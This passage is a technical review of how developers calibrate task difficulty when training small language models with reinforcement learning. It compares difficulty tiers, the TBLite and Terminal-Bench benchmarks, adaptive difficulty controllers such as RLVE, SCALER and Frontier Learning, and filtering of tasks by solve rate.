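The easy tier was too hard for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with 4 billion parameters. It solved none of the 100 test problems in the family that looks for a sequence of colors, even with 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average solve rate on the family below about 0.02%. In one failed attempt, the model's program rejected a tape at the first wrong color instead of continuing to search. Ordinary GRPO made no progress on this family, and the model learned it only after Sun and colleagues gave partial credit early in training. The tier was based on an average over four models, which may not resemble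 the model being trained.

Tiers defined by a generator's settings can be just as uneven. Another part of DELTA asks for a program that predicts where bouncing objects will be at a given time. Sun and colleagues make the task harder with smaller containers, more sides and higher speeds. At the basic setting, GPT-5 solved about 80% of problems with several objects but only about 30% of problems with several containers. At the medium setting, it solved only about 10% of the problems with several objects. Developers who use such a generator need to measure the solve rate for each type of problem, not just for each tier.

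### An easier terminal test for small models

A test made for the strongest models may not show progress in small ones. OpenThoughts, the project behind Raoof and colleagues' work, found that small open models struggled to get a meaningful score on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. The project first made 70 easier tasks and later worked with the companies Snorkel AI and Bespoke Labs to make a set of 100, called OpenThoughts-TBLite.

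Nous Research's *OpenThoughts-TBLite Evaluation Environment* reports that TBLite sorts its tasks into four difficulty tiers by the solve rate of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. The easiest tier has 40 tasks, the next two have 26 each, and the hardest has eight. The set therefore leans towards easy tasks, although Raoof and colleagues describe the tiers as balanced. Scores on TBLite have a correlation of 0.911 with scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so the two benchmarks rank models in much the same order.

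*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both sets. Its 9-billion-parameter model, ReTerm-9B, learned partly by continuing from its own failed attempts.

| Model | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.7% | 7.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.8% | 16.6% |
| TMax-4B (trained from Qwen3.5-4B) | 42.6% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.2% | 20.2% |
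| ReTerm-9B (trained from Qwen3.5-9B) | 60.6% | 34.8% |

TBLite, the easier set, is most useful for the weaker models. TMax-4B gained 10.8 percentage points over its starting model on TBLite but only 2.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which is about two tasks and could be chance. ReTerm-9B improved by 16.4 points on TBLite and 14.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, so either set would have shown its progress. For Qwen3-8B, even TBLite is very hard, because tasks that are easy for Claude Haiku 4.5 can be far too hard for an older open model.

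Scores on TBLite also vary with the test set-up. Xie and colleagues measured 44.2% for Qwen3.5-9B, while Raoof and colleagues measured 32.7% on the same tasks with a different harness and different limits on output and context length. Developers should therefore measure solve rates with the set-up they will use in training.

### Rating a problem by which models can solve it

*Level Up* (Inamdar, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) rates problems by the level of ability at which they become solvable, which an average score over several models does not show. It orders models from weakest to strongest and assigns a problem to level *k* if every model below position *k* fails it and every model from position *k* upwards solves it. It calls such problems *transitional* and discards the others, including any that a weak model solves and a stronger one fails.

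The first series had five Qwen2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. More than four-fifths of 6,500 school mathematics problems from GSM8K were transitional for this series. Another series consisted of checkpoints from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, spaced about five percentage points of accuracy apart. Only about a third of the problems were transitional for that series, probably because when models are so close in ability, the weaker one often does better than the stronger one on individual problems.

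Chance affects these levels. Suppose five models solve a problem at rates of 5%, 30%, 70%, 90% and 98%, and a developer records one answer from each. The problem has a 41% chance of being assigned the third model's level and a 35% chance of being assigned the level just above or below. In most of the remaining cases, the developer would discard it. Recording several answers per model would make the levels more reliable but take more computation.

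Inamdar and colleagues then used the levels to order the training data for small models, with supervised fine-tuning on written solutions rather than reinforcement learning. Training from lower to higher levels usually beat the reverse order, a random mix of the same problems and random sampling from the full dataset. It also beat ordering problems by length or by number of solution steps. In the weakest case, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on levels derived from its own saved copies only matched the result of random sampling from the full dataset. The mathematics runs lasted at most 15 updates, so they show faster early progress but give little evidence about final performance.

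The chess experiments had far more data. Inamdar and colleagues ran Maia-2, a model that imitates human players of a chosen strength, at several strengths. At almost every one, training on puzzles one level above the model's own gave the largest improvement on other puzzles from that higher level. This is partly because the training and test puzzles came from the same level. A comparison with human measures of difficulty is more informative. Ordering by level beat random sampling by 6.0% on puzzles and 9.9% on positions from ordinary games, while ordering by human puzzle rating or solution length did about as well as random sampling. Each measure had its own test set, so these figures are not strictly comparable.

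These results do not apply directly to reinforcement learning. The model in training by definition fails every problem above its own level, so many of these problems would be zero-reward tasks under a pass/fail reward. The levels could still help a developer decide which problems to test next, but the developer would have to check that the small model occasionally solves them.

### Settings go out of date

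Difficulty settings become outdated as models improve. Frontier models scored below 65% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark. According to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks*, an interview with one of the benchmark's creators, frontier models' scores were 20–30% during development and later rose to 75–80%. ReTerm-9B's 34.8% is above the leading models' scores during development. Vals AI, which publishes model rankings, has archived the revised version, Terminal-Bench 2.1.

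Terminal-Bench is now updated continuously. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them for being "saturated", meaning that every model in the latest generation solved them in five attempts out of five. This is a much stricter test than the 70% solve rate at which a lab might stop training on a task. A task that a model solves 70% of the time would usually stay in the benchmark, because the model would succeed in all five attempts only 17% of the time. The highest score on version 4.1 is 71.2%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* page, so the benchmark can still measure improvement.

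Difficulty settings for small models also become outdated. Qwen3.5-4B scores 31.8% on TBLite, more than six times the score of the older Qwen3-8B, which has twice as many parameters. A difficulty tier that suits one 4-billion-parameter model can therefore be wrong for the next. Some developers avoid fixed settings by using task generators that automatically adjust difficulty during training.

Tasks that have become too easy for the strongest models can still be useful for smaller ones. They often come with instructions and graders that many people have already tested, and large models have shown that the tasks can be solved. Terminal-Bench 2.0 is close to becoming too easy for the strongest models, since GPT-5.5 scores 82.7% on it, while Qwen3.5-9B scores only 20.2%.

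## Task generators that adjust difficulty during training

A *controller* is a program that changes a task generator's difficulty parameter during training, based on the model's results on recent tasks. This can keep the tasks matched to the model as it improves. Controllers differ mainly in their starting difficulty and target solve rate, and some cannot lower the difficulty after raising it.

### A level that only goes up

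RLVE, the method that Zeng and colleagues built around their 400 environments, gives each environment an integer difficulty level d, which starts at 0 and has no upper limit. Raising d by one makes the list about 10% longer in a sorting task, adds one point to the network in a route-finding puzzle, and raises the polynomial's degree by two in a problem about finding a polynomial's minimum.

For each environment, the controller keeps a range of levels, which at first contains only level 0. It then repeats these steps:

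1. It picks an environment at random, picks a level at random from that environment's range, and generates a problem.
2. If the problem comes from the top level of the range, it adds the model's attempts and successes to a running count.
3. Once the count covers the attempts at eight problems, it checks the share that succeeded. If this is at least 90%, the top level rises by one. The count then returns to zero, whatever the result.
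4. If the range has grown to more than four levels, it drops the lowest.

The algorithm never lowers the difficulty level. The 90% threshold also makes the training mix fairly easy. When the range has four levels, three-quarters of the problems come from levels that the model has already solved at least 90% of the time. At a solve rate of 90%, only 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures.

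The controller adjusts difficulty slowly when there are many environments. With four levels in the range, only one problem in four counts towards the next check, so each check takes about 32 problems from that environment. With 400 environments sampled equally often, training goes through about 12,800 problems between checks of any one environment.

To compare this controller with fixed difficulty, Zeng and colleagues measured the *effective prompt ratio*, the share of sampled tasks whose attempts do not all receive the same reward. Under pass/fail reward, this is the share of mixed groups. Most of their graders give partial scores, however, so a group with no correct answer still counts as effective if some attempts have the wrong length and others are unreadable. A high ratio therefore shows that the model is getting a signal, but not necessarily that it is solving the tasks.

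In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on sorting and, in a separate run, on multiplication, with difficulty set by either the controller or one of three fixed ranges. With levels 0 to 1, the ratio eventually fell to zero because the model had mastered every problem, and learning stopped. With levels 0 to 20 and 0 to 100, the ratio stayed above zero but well below the controller's, since only a small part of a wide range suits the model at any one time. The controller also matched or beat the fixed 0-to-20 range on new problems from levels 0 to 20, even though that range had the advantage of matching the test.

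### Adjustment and variety in the RLVE results

RLVE continued training ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already trained on about 136,000 problems until it stopped improving. About 1,100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) on RLVE's 400 environments raised the model's average score on six reasoning tests by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training for 3,600 GPU-hours raised it by 0.49 points.

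This comparison does not show that adjusting the difficulty caused the gain. The model had already learned what it could from the old problems, and the 400 environments were new to it, so new tasks at a sensible fixed difficulty might have produced much of the same improvement. A second comparison does not isolate the effect of adjusting difficulty either. In that comparison, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no previous reinforcement learning on reasoning scored about two points higher after RLVE than after the same number of steps on DeepMath-103K, a fixed set of mathematics problems.

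In a separate experiment, Zeng and colleagues isolated the controller's effect by training four models on the same 256 environments, once with the controller and once with levels drawn evenly from 0 to 20. For all four models, the controller gave better results on 50 environments kept out of training. The fixed range was a weak baseline, though. By step 400, no environment under the controller had gone past level 12, so at least 38% of the fixed-range problems came from levels that the models were not ready for. A fixed range tuned separately for each environment would have been a stronger baseline, but tuning it would require knowing in advance how far the model would get in each.

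Training the models on more environments, with the controller in every case, also helped. Each increase, from 1 to 4 to 16 to 256, improved results on the 50 held-out environments. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the gain must have come from having more kinds of problem.

### Starting where the model solves half

*ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8 billion parameters that uses about 0.7 billion of them to process any one token. One stage of its reinforcement learning used RLVE's 400 environments for 400 steps, with 128 problems per step and 16 attempts at each problem. This comes to about 128 problems per environment, not counting those that dynamic sampling discarded because all 16 attempts received the same reward.

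With so few problems, starting at level 0 would have wasted most of the stage. Under RLVE's rule, an environment needs 8 problems to leave level 0, 16 to leave level 1, 24 to leave level 2 and 32 for each level after that, so 128 problems would raise it to level 5 at most. Washbourne and colleagues found that their model could solve some environments beyond level 100 but rarely solved others even at level 0. They therefore searched each environment for the level where the model succeeded in about half of its attempts, and started there.

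Their search assumes that the solve rate falls along a logistic curve as the level rises:

p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

Here d is the difficulty level, m is the level at which the model solves half of its attempts, and s describes how gradually the solve rate falls. A stronger model has a higher m. Designers of school and aptitude tests use the same kind of curve to relate a person's ability to a question's difficulty.

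Suppose s is 1.5 in some environment, and a small model has m = 6 while a larger one has m = 12. The table shows their solve rates and the chance that a group of eight attempts is mixed.

| Level | Small model (m = 6): solve rate | Small model: mixed groups | Larger model (m = 12): solve rate | Larger model: mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 99% | 98% | 14% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 42% | 79% | 85% |
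| 12 | 1.8% | 14% | 50% | 99% |
| 16 | 0.1% | 1% | 6.5% | 42% |

The larger model has the same odds of success at level 16 as the small model has at level 10. At level 16, the larger model can still learn, while the small model almost always gets zero reward. Each extra level roughly halves the odds of success, so if a developer sets the level for the larger model and then trains the small one at that level, the small model's odds will be about 50 times lower than the larger model's.

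### Why the search aims for 50%

Attempts give the most information about m at the level the model solves half the time. For a logistic curve, the Fisher information from one attempt is p(1 − p)/s², which is greatest when p is 0.5. It determines how precisely a given number of attempts can estimate m. An attempt at a level with a solve rate of 6.5% gives about a quarter as much information. At 0.1%, it takes about 250 attempts to match one at 50%, because nearly every attempt fails and would also have failed if m had been somewhat higher or lower.

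A solve rate of 50% also gives the largest share of mixed groups, so the same level is best for measuring the model and for producing updates. However, results at that level give no information about s, because the formula predicts 50% at d = m whatever the value of s. The search therefore has to try some easier and harder levels too.

Washbourne and colleagues combine the two kinds of trial through *Thompson sampling*, which chooses each trial by drawing at random from the current guesses. For each environment, the search starts with a pool of candidate curves, each with its own m and s, all weighted equally. It draws one candidate at random, with higher-weight candidates more likely to be drawn, and calculates the level at which that candidate predicts a 50% solve rate, or occasionally another rate between 25% and 75%. After the model attempts a problem at that level, the search multiplies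 each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate had assigned to the observed number of successes, then draws again.

If the pool held only the two curves in the table and the search drew the one with m = 12, it would test level 12. Suppose the model succeeds in 1 of 16 attempts. The probability of that result is about 22% if m is 6 and 0.02% if m is 12. After this one group of attempts, the m = 6 curve therefore has about 900 times the weight of the m = 12 curve, and the next test will almost certainly be at level 6. When the pool has many candidates, the draws vary widely at first and settle as the weights concentrate. If only a few candidates keep significant weight, the search refills the pool from them and gives recent results more influence than old ones.

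The search uses a frozen copy of the model from the previous training stage, so the model learns nothing from this computation. The search probably takes little compute compared with a stage in which responses ran to about 50,000 tokens.

### Moving in both directions

Once training begins, an environment's level goes up by one if more than 70% of the attempts in a group succeed, and down by one if they all fail. Otherwise it stays the same.

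With 16 attempts, exceeding 70% requires at least 12 successes. This happens in about 4% of groups at a solve rate of 50% and in 45% at a solve rate of 70%. A group has no successes 3% of the time at a solve rate of 20% and 19% of the time at 10%. The level therefore hardly changes while the solve rate is between about 20% and 50%, and the solve rate tends to return to that range from either side. RLVE's controller holds a level until the model solves 90% of attempts. The calculation treats all problems at one level as equally hard. In practice they differ, and each group consists of attempts at a single problem, so an unusually easy or hard problem will sometimes change the level when it should have stayed the same.

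These design choices are sensible, but the evidence for them is indirect. ZAYA1-8B's test scores also reflect its pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, several further stages of reinforcement learning and MaxRL's weighting of rare successes, so they do not show how much the difficulty calibration contributed.

### A target solve rate and a changing set of environments

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also generates its environments automatically. It starts from programming contest problems and uses a language model to write programs that produce random inputs of a chosen size. The model in training must work out the answer for one input by reasoning, and accepted solutions to the contest problem supply the correct answer. This process produced 2,739 environments from 4,973 suitable problems.

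Their controller keeps a difficulty score d for each environment, which can take fractional values. After each step it changes the score according to

d ← d + β(a − τ)

where a is the share of attempts that succeeded, τ is the target solve rate and β sets the speed of adjustment. The score cannot go below 0 or above the environment's maximum. With a target of 50% and β = 1, for example, two successes in eight attempts would lower the score by 0.25. When the score falls between two levels, the controller mixes them, so a score of 2.3 gives three problems in ten at level 3 and the rest at level 2.

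A second mechanism decides which environments to use. Only 64 are active at a time, and each supplies one problem per step. The controller replaces an environment if its difficulty score has not trended upward over the last ten steps, if the model has failed every attempt for five steps, or if the environment has been at its maximum level for five steps. A replaced environment goes back into the pool and may become active again later.

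The no-upward-trend rule will remove many environments soon after their difficulty becomes right for the model. Once the score has settled at that level, it drifts up and down at random, so a line fitted through ten steps will slope downwards about half the time. This may still be a good use of a large pool, because if all 2,739 environments took part, 1,200 steps of 64 problems would give each one only about 28 problems.

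Xu and colleagues compared SCALER with RLVE and with two fixed sets of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy over five tests.

| Training | 1.7-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 25.7% | 35.9% |
| DeepMath-103K (fixed) | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| MATH (fixed) | 38.9% | 52.0% |
| RLVE | 37.8% | 53.5% |
| SCALER | 40.2% | 54.3% |

On the smaller model, RLVE did worse than either fixed set, so an adjustable generator does not always beat a good fixed set. SCALER's lead is also small. When Xu and colleagues lengthened its windows from five steps to ten, its score on the smaller model fell to 38.1%, below both fixed sets. These settings matter about as much as the choice between SCALER and the alternatives, although Xu and colleagues describe the method as insensitive to them.

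Two further experiments on the 4-billion-parameter model tested the controller. Accuracy was lower when random difficulty levels replaced the adjusted ones, and also when problems were sampled from all environments without the replacement rule. The random-level version drew five problems from each environment instead of one, so difficulty was not its only difference from the full method. As in RLVE, variety also helped, and accuracy rose on both models as the number of environments grew from 8 to 2,739.

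### When the level is a poor measure of difficulty

All three controllers rely on higher levels being harder and on the steps between levels being reasonably small. Generators do not always meet these conditions. In RLVE's sorting environment, the first lists are so short that a 10% increase adds less than one number, and the length stays the same for two or three levels in a row. Xu and colleagues report that in one SCALER environment, levels 2 and 3 both give a sequence of two numbers, while level 22 gives a sequence of 318.

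That environment has a worse flaw. In the original contest problem, the solver may reverse the signs of some numbers at the beginning and end of a sequence, and has to find the largest possible sum. The generator that Xu and colleagues print draws only positive numbers, so the best choice is always to change nothing. The printed code may be a simplified version, but as it stands, higher levels only add more numbers to sum, and the task no longer requires the reasoning that made the contest problem interesting.

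Large gaps between levels are harder to handle than levels that are too close together, because a controller can't choose a suitable level if the generator doesn't have one. The polynomial environment in RLVE goes from quadratics at level 0, whose minimum has a one-line formula, to fourth-degree polynomials at level 1, which generally require solving a cubic equation. Suppose a small model always solves the quadratics and never solves the fourth-degree polynomials. Under pass/fail reward, RLVE's controller would move up to level 1 and stay there, with half of the problems too easy and half impossible. ZAYA1-8B's rule would switch back and forth between the two levels. SCALER's score would settle between them, and the environment could hit a 50% target without producing a single group that mixes correct and incorrect answers.

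### Adjusting the amount of support as well as the size

A generator can fill such a gap with a second difficulty parameter. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, did this for models that act on images, for example by looking at pictures of a room and choosing moves to reach a door. Most of the 200 failures they examined from a 4-billion-parameter model came from misreading the picture or misunderstanding the environment's rules, and making the room smaller does not remove either problem.

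They therefore varied how much written support accompanies the picture, which they call a "harness" (unrelated to command-line harnesses). The first of five levels gives the model a description of the picture, a summary of the current state, hints about what to look for and the full rules. Each following level removes one of these, so the last leaves only the picture and the task description. Before training, adding just the state summary raised the model's average success rate on single-answer tasks from 13.5% to 31.7%.

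The controller starts with full support and small problems, and increases the problem size whenever the model does well enough at the current size. Once the model does well at the target size, the controller removes one kind of support and returns to small problems. It keeps including some tasks from earlier support levels so that the model doesn't forget how to solve them.

Zhu and colleagues trained the same model on the same 30 environments, with the same number of problems under each method, to separate the effect of the controller from that of variety. Scores are success rates for single-answer tasks and scaled rewards for multi-turn tasks.

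| Method | Training environments, single answer | Training environments, several turns | New environments, single answer | New environments, several turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 37.7 | 25.4 | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| RLVE's controller | 39.9 | 28.2 | 21.2 | 13.7 |
| Size only | 40.7 | 29.8 | 21.6 | 14.1 |
| Support only | 41.9 | 33.1 | 21.2 | 15.3 |
| Support and size | 45.0 | 36.2 | 22.1 | 16.8 |

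The size-only method closely follows RLVE's, so the difference of up to 1.6 points between their rows gives a rough idea of the noise. The gain from adjusting both is clearly larger than that on the training environments and on new multi-turn tasks. On new single-answer tasks, the gain is about one point, which could be chance.

Variety did not always help these models. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave every environment 256 problems and increased the number of environments. Success on the training environments was highest with 40 of them, at 66.3%, and fell to 42.1% with 160, even though the model had trained on four times as many problems. Success on new environments peaked at 60 training environments. They attribute the decline partly to the images. Training on a mixture of six environments gave performance 10.7% below separate training when the tasks used images, and 1.3%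 below when they used text. The benefit of variety that RLVE and SCALER report may therefore depend on the tasks being text.

### Settings with no known order of difficulty

Many generators have several settings and no obvious way to rank the combinations by difficulty. In the number puzzle Countdown, a developer can choose how many numbers the model must combine, how large they may be, the range of the target and the permitted operations. Six small numbers may be harder or easier to work with than four large ones, and which is harder may vary between models.

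The method in *Frontier Learning* (Faro, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) does not need a ranking. It treats each combination of settings as a separate item and stores a limited number of them. The initial combinations are spread evenly over the whole space, so at least some are likely to suit the model.

The method gives each problem a *regret* of 0 if the model fails every attempt, and otherwise 1 minus the share of attempts that succeeded. With eight attempts, one success gives a regret of 0.875, four give 0.5, and eight give 0. A combination's regret is the average over its recent problems, and the method samples combinations with high regret more often. It adds a bonus that grows with the time since a combination was last used, so that it eventually updates old estimates.

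Maximising regret leads to harder problems than targeting a 50% solve rate. For a problem with solve rate p and n attempts, the expected regret is 1 − (1 − p)^n − p. This is largest at a solve rate of about 26% with eight attempts and about 17% with 16. A small model would therefore spend more of its training on tasks it seldom solves, and increasing the number of attempts per problem would also make those tasks harder.

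The method sometimes adds a new combination to the store by drawing one at random from the whole space. More often, it takes a combination that the model solves between 5% and 95% of the time and changes one setting slightly. This change can make the problems harder or easier, and the method uses the regret on the new problems to judge which. When the store is full, the method removes the combination with the lowest priority.

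Faro and colleagues tested this on one generator at a time, so a wider choice of task types cannot explain the gains. On Countdown, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 50.9% after 200 steps, compared with 44.7% for the best alternative. The gains on two other tasks were about four points, with more overlap between runs. The largest gain came on a task about the probabilities of dice rolls, where training lasted 500 steps. The table shows the results on that task when they removed parts of the method.

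| Version | Accuracy on dice problems |
|---|---|
| Best alternative method | 33.3% |
| Regret and random new combinations, no small changes | 33.5% |
| Small changes, no regret | 47.1% |
| Regret and small changes, no random new combinations | 62.5% |
| Full method | 71.8% |

Small changes to combinations that the model could partly solve made the biggest difference. The alternatives plateaued after 100 to 200 steps, and none exceeded 5.5% on either of the two hardest groups of problems, where the full method reached 72.6% and 20.7%. Most of the alternatives used a fixed store of combinations, and none used a controller with ordered levels, such as RLVE's or SCALER's. Dice problems have a fairly natural order, since more dice and more faces usually make them harder, so a simple sequence of levels might also have done well.

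### Noisy and outdated estimates

Every controller acts on a small sample of attempts. If RLVE's check covers eight problems with 16 attempts each, a model with a true solve rate of 85% passes the 90% threshold about 4% of the time. Because the count restarts after each check and the level never goes down, one lucky result raises the level permanently, and this is more likely than not to happen within 20 checks. At 85% this does limited harm, since the next level is probably not much harder. It would do more harm if the model later got worse at the task, for example because training on other environments interfered. ZAYA1-8B's rule and SCALER's score can both recover from this.

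SCALER measures each environment with one problem and eight attempts per step, which gives a very rough estimate. A small β smooths out the noise in the difficulty score, but the rule for unlearnable environments uses the raw results. Five steps without a success means 40 failed attempts in a row, which would happen 13% of the time in an environment with a 5% solve rate. When Xu and colleagues shortened the rule's window to a single step, along with the window for environments at their maximum level, average accuracy fell from 40.2% to 38.9%. They suggest that the shorter window removed environments on which the model was only temporarily doing worse.

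Delayed results cause a different error. In ZAYA1-8B's training, some processors generated attempts while others updated the model, so a group of attempts could finish after the level had already changed. Suppose an environment moves from level 10 to 11 while three more groups at level 10 are still in progress. If all three finish with 80% successes, a rule that counted all three would raise the level to 14, although the model has not yet tried level 11. Washbourne and colleagues therefore ignore a high score unless the group's level matches the current one. RLVE's controller avoids this error because it counts only attempts at the top level. In Frontier Learning, a combination's regret may include results from a weaker version of the model, and the time bonus corrects this only when the combination comes up again.

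### Environments with no solvable level

A controller can lower the difficulty only as far as the generator allows. If a small model fails every attempt at level 0, RLVE's controller leaves the environment there and continues to sample it as often as any other. With 40 such environments out of 400, a tenth of all sampled problems would produce no signal. ZAYA1-8B's training had the same weakness because it prioritized the environments it had sampled least, but its search identified the environments the model could rarely solve before the stage began.

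SCALER drops such an environment after five steps but may draw it again later, so the model can retry it after improving in other environments. In Frontier Learning, a combination that the model never solves has a regret of zero and soon leaves the store. If the model fails at every combination in the store, all the regrets are zero and don't indicate which combinations to try next. The method then depends on random draws to find one the model can solve.

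In the joint runs of Zeng and colleagues, some environments were still at level 0 after 400 steps. A model stays at level 0 whether it solves 85% of the problems there or none of them, so a developer has to check the solve rate to decide whether to keep the environment.

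## Removing tasks the model cannot solve

When a generator's problems are too hard, a controller can ask for easier ones. A fixed collection, such as an archive of competition problems, has no setting to lower. Many developers instead find out in advance which tasks the model cannot solve, remove them and train on the rest. What remains is a *reduced task set*, and building one takes four steps:

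1. Choose a *reference model* to make the attempts. It can be the model in training or a different one.
2. Have it attempt every task N times. Developers have used values of N from 5 to 72.
3. Discard every task whose share of successes falls outside a chosen range, such as 12.5% to 50%.
4. Train on the tasks that are left.

Most filters also discard tasks that are too easy, since these produce few mixed groups. A filter uses compute to test each task once, while dynamic sampling discards uniform groups only after the model has made the attempts, so it uses that compute again every time the task comes up. In the four-task example, removing C and D would raise the small model's share of mixed groups from 33% to 66%, but the model would lose any chance of learning C later.

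### The comparison in INTELLECT-2

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on computers supplied by contributors around the world. Before that run, they tested filtering problems by difficulty on a 7-billion-parameter model, using GRPO and about 40,000 mathematics problems. The average reward barely moved when they trained on the full set, but it rose clearly when they kept only the problems that the model had solved one to four times in eight attempts before training.

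The two reward curves are averages over different problems, which exaggerates the contrast. Suppose a third of the problems are in the useful range, and training raises the solve rate on them from 30% to 50% while the rest stay near 0% or 100%. The average reward rises by 20 points on the reduced set and by less than 7 on the full set, although the model has learned the same amount. The reduced set does have an advantage, because the model visits each useful problem three times as often for the same computation. But Jaghouar and colleagues compared rewards, not scores on a common test, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

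Their filter also removed easy and hard problems together, so the comparison does not separate the two effects. *SwS* reports an experiment on the difficulty of the remaining problems. After some initial reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 200 more steps on its original problems plus 40,000 new ones. The new problems were ones it solved five to seven times in eight in one version, three to five times in another, and one to four times in a third. With the easiest set, test scores were highest at first but then stopped improving. With the two harder sets, scores rose more slowly but for longer, and they rose longest with the hardest set.

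All three versions left out problems with no successes, so the experiment supports an upper limit of about half but does not show whether removing unsolved problems helps. The best evidence on that is the experiment by Chakma and colleagues, in which removing hard problems changed test accuracy by too little to detect. Removing unsolved tasks probably helps mainly by saving computation.

### Choosing the reference model

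Jaghouar and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model to filter the data for their 32-billion-parameter run. This saved compute, but it measured the smaller model's solve rates rather than those of the model being trained. If the smaller model makes twice as many errors per step, the problems it solves 12.5% to 50% of the time are ones the larger model solves about 35% to 71% of the time, which is still a good range. But the filter also removes some harder problems that the larger model could learn from. When the smaller model solves a problem 2% of the time, it has an 85% chance of failing all eight attempts, although under the same assumption the larger model would solve that problem about 14% of the time.

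*Magistral* (2025), the report on the company Mistral's first reasoning models, describes a way to reduce these losses. The developers started with 501,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. An older general model, Mistral Large 2, tried each problem 16 times, and the developers removed those it never solved or nearly always solved. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 24-billion-parameter model on the rest, solely to grade difficulty. This stronger model tried all the original problems 16 times each, including those removed earlier. The developers then dropped the easiest problems, the unsolved ones and some with suspect answers, which left 38,000.

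The second pass was needed because the first model would have discarded many problems that a better one could learn from. If Mistral Large 2 solves a problem 2% of the time, it has a 72% chance of failing all 16 attempts. If the stronger model solves the same problem 30% of the time, that chance is 0.3%. This calculation supports grading twice but doesn't measure how much the second pass improved the final model.

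The opposite error is to use a reference model that is too strong, which keeps tasks that the small model never solves. Skywork's mathematics problems come with a record of how larger models did on each one. In *Structure Over Scale*, a comparison of ways to update 8-billion-parameter models, Kazakov and Javat (2026) used this record to build a deliberately hard set of 6,702 problems that a 32-billion-parameter model solved in fewer than 19% of its attempts. After training on this set, Qwen 3 8B reached only 15–19% accuracy.

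Difficulty ratings that are not based on attempts to solve the tasks are even less reliable. Kazakov and Javat built another set from the 5,399 problems in DeepMath-103K rated at least 8.5 out of 10 for difficulty. Qwen 3 8B reached 76–84% on that set with most training methods, while Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, which are about the same size, never got above 4%. Kazakov and Javat tentatively link the difference to Qwen's longer pretraining. A developer could not have predicted it from the ratings and parameter counts.

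The most direct way to find these tasks is to test them on the model that is about to be trained. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning*, did this with the checkpoint of their 12.7-billion-parameter model from immediately before reinforcement learning. The model attempted each task five times, and they kept the mathematics and programming tasks that it solved one to four times. For tasks that test whether a model follows instructions, the upper limit was two successes. They had reason to distrust substitutes for the real model, because training settings that raised an earlier version's score on AIME 2024 by about 18% had left the fine-tuned version no better, or worse.

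Even so, they first narrowed the data using a stronger model's results, which *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) had already published. For programming, they kept only tasks that a 30-billion-parameter model had solved one to ten times in 16. This saved attempts, but the upper limit may have been a mistake. If the larger model solves a task 70% of the time, a model with twice the error rate solves it about half the time, which is ideal for training. The loss would be small only if the two models were about equally strong.

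Which problems a model appears unable to solve also depends on when it is tested. *SwS* compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the pretrained one, one trained on written solutions, and one that had been through a short first stage of reinforcement learning. The version with reinforcement learning failed all eight attempts on the smallest share of problems, and the version trained on solutions did so on a larger share than the pretrained one. The pretrained model could therefore quickly learn to solve many of the problems it had failed, and a filter based on that model would have removed them.

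*SwS* filtered newly generated problems separately for each of its four models, using the version trained with reinforcement learning and keeping problems with a solve rate of 25% to 75%. Although the smallest model failed every attempt on more problems than the others did, about 35% of the problems passed the filter for every model. Each model therefore got a similar number of problems suited to its ability.

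### Separating faulty tasks from hard ones

Cheng and colleagues used a weak model with 7 billion parameters and a strong model with 30 billion, partly to find faulty tasks. Their collection covers mathematics, programming, science, logic, predicting the output of code, and questions about tables. Each model attempted every task 16 times. Cheng and colleagues discarded a task if the weak model solved it at least 15 times, if the strong model never solved it, or if the weak model solved it more often than the strong one.

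They treat a task that the strong model never solves as probably ambiguous, wrongly labelled or unsuitable. To catch more wrong labels, they also remove tasks that the weak model solves more often than the strong one. In such cases they found that the stored answer was often wrong, and they suspect that the weak model had memorized it. With only 16 attempts per model, chance can produce the same pattern. If both models have a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, the weak one solves it more often in 43% of cases, and the filter discards a good task.

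This filter sets no minimum solve rate for the weak model. A task that the weak model fails 16 times and the strong model solves 16 times passes easily. For science questions, Cheng and colleagues required a gap of at least 50 percentage points between the two solve rates. They take a large gap as a sign that a model can learn more from training on the task. Under pass/fail reward, however, such a task does not help if the small model never solves it. Including some zero-reward tasks did not prevent learning overall. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole collection averaged 43.3% over 17 tests, compared with 35.4% for the best similar model trained on other data.

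Solve-rate filters remove some problems with wrong reference answers without a special rule, because a model rarely repeats the mistake in the reference. *SwS* measured this on 500 problems with known answers. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the reference answers, and *SwS* kept the 444 problems on which it answered consistently. Of these reference answers, 94.4% were right. *SwS* then removed problems on which another model of the same size matched the reference in fewer than a quarter of its attempts. This left 407 problems, with 97.5% of the reference answers right. By these figures, the filter removed about 15 problems with wrong answers and about 22 that had correct answers but were hard.

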